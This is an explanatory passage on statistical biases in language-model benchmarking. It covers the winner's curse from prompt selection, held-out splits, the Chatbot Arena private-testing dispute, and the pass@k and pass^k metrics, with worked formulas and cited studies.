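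A few points can still change which of two closely matched models scores higher. Rosenthal and colleagues tried their 48 layouts on two commercial models, GPT-5.2-mini and GPT-5.2-nano, and each model's score varied by about 4 points. The models' average scores were 10 points apart, and GPT-5.2-mini scored higher under every layout. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL were only 3 points apart on average, and the smaller one scored higher under 7 of the 48 layouts.

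## Why the best of many tried setups overstates performance

Rosenthal and colleagues tested each model with 48 layouts, and a developer who wanted a high number could publish the highest of the 48 scores. That score would beat the others partly because some layouts suit a model better and partly through luck. Picking the highest score favors good luck over bad, so the luck doesn't cancel out in the long run. Statisticians call this the selection effect, or the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

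### The size of the effect

Suppose two prompts are equally good, with true accuracy $\mu$, and a test gives them the scores $X_1$ and $X_2$. The higher score is the average of the two plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(X_1,X_2)=\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}+\frac{|X_1-X_2|}{2}.$$

The first term equals $\mu$ on average. The second is never negative, so the higher score exceeds $\mu$ on average unless the two prompts always tie.

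With $m$ equally good prompts whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$, the expected highest score is

$$\mu+e_m\,\sigma,$$

where $e_m$ is the expected highest of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.87 for 20.

If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on 200 items, the standard error of each score is 3.2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will then be about $1.87\times3.2\approx6$ points too high. A developer who reports only that score will publish roughly 76% instead of 70%.

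Independent errors are unrealistic, though, because all 20 prompts face the same 200 items. If the items happen to be easy, every score rises and no prompt gains an edge. To allow for this, split each error into a part that all prompts share, $Z_0$, and a part of its own, $Z_j$, both standard normal:

$$X_j=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. The shared part can make the reported score too high or too low, but only the separate parts affect which prompt wins, so the expected overstatement shrinks to $e_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the overstatement from 6 points to 3. At 70% accuracy, two prompts with that correlation get different marks on about one item in ten.

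The same formula gives these overstatements, in points, for other numbers of prompts on 200 items:

| Equally good prompts tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

Most of the overstatement arises within the first 20 prompts, and going from 20 to 100 adds only about one point in the last column. The number of items matters more. Because $\sigma$ is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, using four times as many items halves the overstatement.

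A leaderboard produces the same effect even when nobody tunes anything, because readers look at whichever model came first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the leaders' scores. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew about 270 of the 500 tasks at random (with replacement), ranked all 173 entries on each draw, and recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged these differences, scaled the result to the full benchmark, and estimated an overstatement of 0.9 points for the two entries tied at 79.2%.

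That is less than you might expect from the table for 173 candidates, presumably because most entries were too weak to have any chance of winning. It is still large compared with typical increases in the top score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, the estimated overstatements were 3.1 and 3.9 points.

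Xu and colleagues also tested their correction directly by picking the leader on a random half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. Using only half the tasks increases the bias by a factor of about 1.4, so the full leaderboards are less biased than the ones in this test.

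### Separating the real gain from the luck

Prompts are seldom all equally good, and a search for a better one often finds it. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $s=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ be the noise that affects the choice. If both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average prompt that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

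In the example with 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.75, $s$ is 1.6 points. If the prompts' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring prompt will score about 4.8 points above the average prompt. About 2.9 of those points would carry over to new items, and the other 1.9 are luck. The overstatement is largest when the prompts are equally good, because the differences in their scores are then entirely luck.

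*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a prediction of how much of the winner's lead is real in systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep whichever version scores best. Across nine settings, with 16 to 128 items used to choose the winner, the predicted share differed from the actual share by 0.10 on average. The prediction was much less precise for any single winner.

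Much of this searching is now automatic. In automated prompt optimization, a program proposes prompts, scores them on a set of items, and uses the results to choose or rewrite them. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports on 17 prompts edited by such a program. The edits raised scores by 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 points on test items, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. On MMLU, the gain fell only from 2.9 points to 2.6, but on the other benchmarks it fell from 15.0 to 8.9. Of the 12 runs that improved on the tuning items, three did slightly worse on the test items.

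*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a similar result for an agent that searches for sources and writes reports. The prompt search used only 24 tasks to choose between prompts. On 500 new tasks that shared no topics with those 24, the chosen prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was clear but smaller than the one on the 24 tasks, and the paper attributes the difference to choosing on a small sample with a noisy grader.

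An optimizer can do more damage than the formula for equally good prompts implies, because it doesn't draw its candidates at random. It reads the failures and writes instructions to prevent them, and it could even paste the tuning items into the prompt. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts tuned on 30 examples by the optimizer GEPA scored 34.0% on test questions, while the untouched starting prompt scored 62.4%. Selection luck alone would inflate the tuning score without making the prompt worse, so the 28-point loss means that the new instructions hurt performance on other questions. The test set had only 50 questions, but the gap is too large to blame on chance.

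Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tried two kinds of automated search on 11 open models, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In their main comparison, the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value when measured on the same items used to select it. The reference value comes from a rule that weights all shortlisted prompts almost equally, since a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The measured bias therefore includes the winner's real advantage over an average prompt as well as luck.

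Another method they tried gives a cleaner comparison. They picked the winner on half the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Picking and scoring the winner on the same items gave a score 0.7 to 0.9 points higher in all four combinations of subject and search method. A small part of that gap may reflect a real difference in prompt quality, because choosing on half the items sometimes picks a worse prompt.

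A difference of less than a point can be enough to change a conclusion. GLM-4 scored 25.5% on the mathematics questions with the default prompt. The best prompt that the DSPy optimizer found with the smallest search budget seemed to improve on this, scoring 25.7% when the same questions were used to choose the prompt and to score it. When half the questions were used for choosing and the other half for scoring, the chosen prompt averaged 24.5%, so GLM-4's users would probably have been better off with the default.

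### How often the winner changes

If luck plays a large part in which prompt scores best, a different sample of items should often produce a different winner. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 handwritten prompts and three small open models. It ranked all 20 prompts on random samples of 50, 100 or 200 items from GSM8K and MMLU, with five samples of each size.

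The prompt rankings were often fairly stable across samples, but the top prompt kept changing. For Qwen2.5-7B with 200 MMLU items, the average rank correlation between samples was 0.86, yet four different prompts came first across the five samples. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first in each sample. Bad prompts reliably ranked near the bottom, but the good ones were too close together to separate with 200 items.

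When the best few prompts are nearly equal, a developer who picks the second-best by mistake loses little performance. But the chosen prompt's score still overstates its true performance, and the overstatement is worst in such near-ties.

Du and colleagues propose choosing prompts more cautiously, by subtracting a penalty for unstable results from each prompt's average score. On samples not used to choose the prompt, this rule did better than picking the highest average in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight. Its largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2%, came with only 50 items and a lot of variation between samples. These results only weakly support the rule, and it doesn't remove the bias from the published score. Removing that bias still requires testing the chosen prompt on new items.

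### Tuning on some items and reporting on others

The standard remedy is to choose the setup on one set of items and compute its final score on another. Any luck that helped the chosen setup on the first set gives it no advantage on the second, so the second score is right on average. Nori and colleagues did this with Medprompt.

Organizations that test models for dangerous capabilities have made this part of their procedures. They usually call the tuning elicitation, meaning deliberate work on prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a trained model can do. In early guidelines, METR (2024), a research group that tests AI agents, told evaluators to improve an agent on development tasks and then score it on test tasks. A much higher score on the development tasks is a warning sign, and METR suggests then also trying an agent with less tuning to see whether the tuning has lowered the test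 score, as it evidently did in *MAGE*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test data from leaking into the tuning, and report failed attempts as well as successful ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites the institute's protocol for a three-way division of the items:

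- An exploratory set of about two to five items, which the tester reads closely to learn how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score only.

No item may belong to two sets, and testers shouldn't look at the evaluation set while they are tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb. What matters is the absolute number of items in each set, so a tester with a very large benchmark doesn't need to use three quarters of it for tuning. The evaluation set also works properly only once, because a tester who dislikes the final score, changes the prompt and tries again is now using that set for tuning.

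On a benchmark of 10,000 items, the split reduces precision only slightly, since a quarter of the items gives a standard error of less than one percentage point at 70% accuracy. The loss is much larger on small benchmarks, where the recommended share leaves 40 to 59 of GPQA Diamond's questions for the final score, and six to nine of one year's AIME questions.

In the example with 200 items, a score from an evaluation set of 50 has a standard error of 6.5 points. The winner's score on all 200 items is 3 points too high on average, but its typical total error (the root mean square of bias and noise together) is only about 4.2 points, so it is more accurate despite its bias.

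The case for splitting anyway is that noise and bias affect scores differently. Noise is as likely to lower a developer's score as to raise it, and readers can see its size from the error bar. The bias always raises the score, most of all for developers who tried the most setups, and an ordinary error bar doesn't reveal it.

Making the tuning set small saves items for the evaluation set, but it also makes differences between prompts harder to detect. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether a source supported claims each got 16 of 24 development items right. On 120 held-out items, their scores differed by 8.3 percentage points, and 24 items were too few to realistically detect a difference of that size.

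Repeated splitting makes better use of a small benchmark. The tester fixes a shortlist of prompts, divides the items at random, picks the best prompt on one part and scores it on the other. After many random divisions, the average score draws on every item, but within each division no prompt is scored on the items used to pick it. Zhang and colleagues base their method on such splits. Because the best prompt may differ between splits, the average estimates the performance to expect from picking a prompt this way and then using it, not the score of one particular prompt. The shortlist also has to be written without looking at the benchmark items. If the developer or the optimizer used those items while writing the prompts, splitting them later can't remove the resulting bias.

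### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with no fixed set of test questions. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other.

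Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased variants in the arena and published only the result they preferred. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

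"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment to show how selection could affect scores on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates a developer who tests more and more variants, but it reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

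LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning about 52% of votes against an equal opponent, and says the effect fades as new votes come in. It also says that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any developer may test variants, and that this policy has been public since March 2024.

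The complaint stands even though the margins overlap, because two identical models should differ only by chance, and a developer allowed to publish the higher score benefits from that chance. The margins help to estimate the benefit. They were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of 10 or 11 points if they are 95% intervals. The best of two equal variants would then score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of 50 would score 11 points too high, which matches LMArena's estimate. Selection therefore inflates scores, but probably by much less than 100 points once a model has a few thousand votes.

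A larger gain would require variants that differ in quality, and then much of the gain would be real. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to use the arena to find their best model. That defence works as long as most of the votes behind the published score were cast after the developer chose the model, because those fresh votes serve as an evaluation set. In its reply, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including publishing every variant's score and limiting developers to perhaps three private variants at a time.

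Llama 4 became the most prominent case for a different reason. Meta's April 2025 launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, credited an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with 1417 points in the arena, but Meta released a different version to the public. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also warns that the scores of neighbouring models are often very close.

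Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a January 2026 interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

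Luck may have contributed to the 1417 points, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of the other private variants, so outsiders can't tell how much. The main problem was that the score was for a model the public couldn't download, and more votes for the experimental version would not have fixed that.

### Advantages that new items don't remove

Testing on held-out items removes only the part of a score that comes from luck with particular items. Other advantages carry over to new items and can still make the score misleading.

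Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured how much scores vary between reruns of the same setup and between setups that differ in details most reports leave out. They tested small open reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME and GPQA Diamond. With 64 attempts per question, rerunning the same setup changed the scores by at most 1.4 points. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed them by less than 2 points, and using a different published version of the AIME questions changed them by up to 3.9 points.

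They also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Scores varied much more between seeds than between ordinary reruns, and a small model with a favourable seed sometimes matched a larger one. Averaging 16 attempts didn't remove this variation, because attempts with the same seed largely repeat each other. A favourable seed's advantage comes from luck and should vanish on new questions.

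Some open-source testing programs always list the correct answer as option A on GPQA Diamond. When Sun and colleagues moved it, scores mostly changed by more than 5 points, and they were consistently highest with the answer in first place. A developer who used such a program would get the same advantage on held-out questions if the program also put their correct answers first, so the gain would be repeatable even though it had nothing to do with science.

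Developers gain another repeatable advantage when they tune their own model but not its competitors. If a developer spends a week on prompts for its own model and tests a rival with the first prompt that works, the resulting gap can persist no matter how many new items are added. Critics of machine-learning research call this "nerfing" the baseline and classify it as a form of cherry-picking, separate from contamination (letting test data influence the model) and from misreporting what was done. A developer can nerf a rival by putting less work into the rival's prompt or into settings such as temperature. The counterpart is "hacking", where the developer tries several harnesses, prompts or subsets of the benchmark and keeps the one that makes its own model look best. Choosing a weak rival for the comparison also counts as hacking.

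Developers can unintentionally understate a rival model's performance. They know how their own models behave and notice when a prompt fails, but they have little reason to investigate a rival's low score.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how far unequal prompting can move a ranking. It tested six embedding models, which convert text into vectors for searching and sorting, on 11 datasets with about 40 reasonable prompts each. It then compared the results with published scores on MTEB, a public benchmark that lets developers supply the prompt for their own model. Most models' published scores were above their median across the tested prompts, but some were far below it, so default prompts don't always inflate scores.

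When bge-large got its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth to third. When one model got its best prompts and the others got their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which was last under the defaults. No public leaderboard allows the second arrangement, but a company that runs all the tests for its own announcement could produce it. The models are small. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also chose the best prompts using the same data they scored, so some of these changes in rank may be due to luck.

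Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that helps one model often doesn't help another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve the problem. It is fairer to give each model its own prompt and the same amount of tuning. Suppose two models are equally good, and so are all 20 prompts in the earlier example. If a developer tries all 20 prompts on one model and reports its best score on the 200 shared items, but tries only one prompt on the other, the first model will appear about 3 points better. If both get 20, the two overstatements cancel on average. Equal tuning is harder to define when people write the prompts, since 20 attempts by someone who knows a model well help more than 20 by someone who doesn't.

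## Counting a task as solved when any attempt succeeds

A developer can also raise a score without changing the prompt, by reporting pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The grader uses the answer key to find the successful attempt, so a user who can't tell which attempt is correct will end up with a correct answer less often than the pass@k rate.

### Calculating pass@k

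Let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt at an item succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for that item

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The benchmark's score is the average over all items. An item with a 30% chance of success per attempt contributes 0.30 with one attempt, 0.83 with five and 0.97 with ten.

Testers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate it. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula. If 3 of 10 attempts were correct, this gives $1-0.7^5\approx0.832$ for pass@5. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this naive method gives results that are too low on average. For $n$ attempts of which $c$ were correct, they use

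$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1-21/252\approx0.917$.

The naive method is equivalent to drawing five of the ten attempts and putting each one back, so the same failure can come up twice. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the five attempts are all different. Each failure drawn leaves fewer in the pool, so the chance of drawing only failures falls from 0.168 to 0.083.

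If $p$ is 0.3, the naive answer of 0.832 is exactly right, but the tester doesn't know $p$, and ten attempts could easily have produced two or four successes instead of three. Over many repetitions, the naive method averages only 0.760, because one fewer success lowers its estimate more than one extra success raises it. Chen and colleagues' estimator averages 0.832, because any five different attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^5$ and the estimator averages over every possible set of five.

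The bias of the naive method shrinks as $n$ grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. A developer who ran more attempts would therefore seem to have a better model. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per item to estimate scores for $k$ up to 100.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose model A always solves 60% of the items and never solves the rest, while model B solves each item half the time. The last column of this table gives pass^k, the share of items on which all k attempts succeed.

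| | One attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A leads by 10 points on one attempt, B leads by 40 on pass@10, and A leads by 60 on pass^10. B overtakes A with only two attempts, scoring 75%. The six scores behind these leads are all correct, so each developer could truthfully announce that its model had won.

First-attempt scores alone are not enough to predict these reversals. Putting A's average of 60% into the formula for pass@10 would give 99.99%, although A never solves more than 60% of the items. The tester has to apply the formula to each item separately and then average the results.

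Real models fall between these extremes. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists results on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 short Python problems. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scores higher than Meta's Code-LLaMA-Python-13B, 47.0% to 43.3%. The Meta model scores higher with ten attempts (77.4% to 74.9%) and with 100 (94.1% to 92.1%). The survey collected these figures from different publications, which may have used different settings, and gaps this small on 164 problems could be due to chance.

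Averaging extra attempts, as testers do for a first-attempt score, makes the score more precise without raising it. How much precision they add depends on the model. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average over $M$ items with $N$ runs each as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{v}{N}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $p$ between items and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. For model B, all the variation is between runs, so ten runs on 200 items cut the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.1. Model A never varies between runs, so its standard error stays at 3.5 points however often the tester repeats the test.

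### From Codex to 10,000 attempts

Earlier researchers had used pass@k for code, but Chen and colleagues' paper introducing OpenAI's code-writing model Codex made it well known. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% at least once with 100 attempts per problem.

Much of such a rise comes from problems the model rarely solves. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex's chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, Codex is practically certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third. The average success rate over the three problems rises from 36% to 80% with no change to the model.

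The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, since a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one has to succeed. Chen and colleagues used these two temperatures to compare models of different sizes, so their pass@1 and pass@100 curves come from different settings.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended the method to as many as 10,000 attempts. Their measure, coverage, is identical to pass@k on code. The small open model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

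Coverage $c$ often followed a simple curve,

$$c\approx\exp(a\,k^{b}),$$

with $a$ and $b$ both negative, although some models didn't fit it well. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results predicts 27% for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. Those five attempts per task cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark. With the same harness, one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51. Repeated attempts with a cheap model could thus beat a single attempt with an expensive one, provided that something could identify the successful attempts.

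### Training that raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256

More recently, researchers have used pass@k to study what training does to a model. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and making the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) examined whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Across several training methods and model families, the trained model could do better than the original model with one attempt per problem, yet solve fewer problems when both had many attempts at each.

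An invented benchmark of two problems shows how both can happen. Before training, the model solves one problem 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. After training, it always solves the easier problem and never the harder one, so its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to problems like the harder one, which the original model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Training typically samples a small group of attempts per problem. If the chance of success is 1%, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92% of the time, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce. Updates from other problems also make the model favor its usual approaches more, so the rare correct solution may disappear before training has sampled it often enough.

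Zhou tested this explanation by training a 7-billion-parameter open model on competition mathematics. After ordinary training, the model no longer solved some of these rarely solved problems. A modified version of the training kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the original had failed all eight trial attempts, and it did better than ordinary training on both pass@1 and pass@256. This supports the explanation, but only for one small model and one subject.

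The trained model is the better choice for anyone who asks a question once. The loss matters to people who generate hundreds of attempts and check them automatically, and to researchers who want to know what a model can produce at all. Yue and colleagues explicitly use pass@k for that second purpose, not as a measure of practical usefulness. Zhou recommends reporting the whole curve, at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, which would let each reader find the relevant point.

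### When pass@k is a usable result

A user can achieve the pass@k score in practice if a reliable checker exists and failed attempts do little harm. Formal proof is the best case. In the proof language Lean, a program accepts only valid proofs, so a mathematician can generate 1,000 attempts and keep one that the program accepts. On such a benchmark, pass@1000 is the share of problems the mathematician can expect to solve with 1,000 attempts at each.

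Software is a weaker case, because the person using the model may not have the tests. Brown and colleagues treat coverage on SWE-bench Lite as real performance, since unit tests can check each repair. But some of the tests that grade a repair were part of the official fix, so a developer facing a new bug wouldn't have them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with autocomplete tools, which have no tests to run and should show the user only one suggestion. Choosing that suggestion without tests usually recovers only part of the gain from repeated attempts.

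Checkers also make mistakes, and repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different verdicts on the same repair, although their results were similar without those tasks. If each wrong repair has a 1% chance of passing the tests, a model that can't solve the task at all has a 92% chance of getting credit for it in 250 attempts.

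Brown and colleagues found a question in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-70B never gave the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts and so got no credit, while the smaller Llama-3-8B did give it and got credit.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Brown and colleagues compare repeated attempts at such problems to "rolling the dice" until a correct solution also happens to pass the tests.

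Failed attempts can cause problems even with a perfect checker. A customer service agent that cancels the wrong flight on its first attempt has already harmed the customer, even if its second attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries on long tasks use a lot of time and computing power.

On multiple-choice questions, pass@k mostly rewards guessing. A model that picks randomly among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts and a 94% chance in ten, so a pass@10 score on GPQA Diamond would mean little. Open-ended questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of being right at least once.

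Researchers have to read a model's working to find out how often a correct answer comes from a lucky guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the listed answer, and the reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the four invalid ones were for a problem whose listed answer was wrong. Lucky guesses were evidently rare in this sample, but it didn't include Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that they report went from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH benchmark with 10,000 attempts.

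### Success on every attempt

Someone who wants to leave a task to a model without checking the result needs the opposite measure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for this purpose. For one item it is $p^k$, and the estimator for $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 8 correct attempts out of 10 and $k=5$, this gives $56/252\approx0.22$. The naive method of raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 0.33, and here its estimates are too high on average.

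In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a customer played by a second language model. The agent can look up and change orders or flight bookings and must follow the company's rules. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was below 25%.

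The drop would be much larger if all tasks were equally hard. With a 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would be only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and likely to fail on others, which puts it somewhere between models A and B. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the trials probably differed mainly in the customer's wording.

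#### Reliability as a separate property

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure whether an agent behaves the same way when run again (consistency), whether it still performs well when conditions change (robustness), whether it can predict its own failures (predictability) and how much damage those failures do (safety). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran each task five times.

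Consistency in this sense differs from pass^k, because an agent that fails the same task five times out of five is consistent but gets no credit under pass^k. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that two agents with the same accuracy may fail on a fixed set of tasks or on different tasks each time. A company can avoid giving an agent a fixed set of tasks it fails, but it can't do this if the failures change from one run to the next.

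Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability figure combines consistency, robustness and predictability, so it can't show whether repeated runs in particular became less erratic. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. They also found that grading errors in τ-bench distorted the predictability scores, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

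#### One hundred attempts and three thresholds

A tester can also set a threshold between "any attempt" and "every attempt". In the Wharton business school's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o every question in GPQA Diamond 100 times, using the benchmark's standard prompt. The model answered about 47% of the questions correctly in at least 51 attempts, 36% in at least 90 and 30% in all 100. Meincke and colleagues consider pass@100 generally unsuitable for judging real-world use, since it would count a question as solved even if the model got it wrong 99 times.

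They compare all three results with 25%, the success rate of a random guess, and conclude that GPT-4o didn't significantly beat guessing at the strictest threshold. But 25% is the right baseline only for a model that guesses once and then repeats the same letter. A model that guessed afresh each time would practically never be right 100 times in a row. Repeated guesses are plausible here because the temperature was 0, so the 30% may include some lucky ones. Still, failing to significantly beat 25% doesn't show that GPT-4o was only guessing.

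The threshold also determined whether the prompt seemed to matter. Removing the answer-formatting instruction lowered GPT-4o's result by 8.6 points at the strictest threshold, but by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points at the 51% threshold. This may be because one unreadable response in 100 is enough to fail a question at the strictest threshold.

Politeness had large effects on individual questions, but these effects cancelled out overall. Starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed prompt templates.

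#### Easy questions, sixteen times

GPT-4o is an old model that doesn't reason before answering, and GPQA Diamond is hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 much newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. This Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four variants of the same task. They ran every prompt six times. Their main measure, family pass^4, requires success on four attempts at each of the four variants, or 16 in all.

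| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The two GPT-6.2 models swap ranks on pass@4, but the difference is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one attempt and by 29 on family pass^4. The gap widens mostly because success rates multiply across the four variants in a family. If the variants failed independently, Opus 5.5's pass^4 of 87.8% would give $0.878^4\approx59\%$ for a whole family, close to the 63% that Kelly and colleagues measured.

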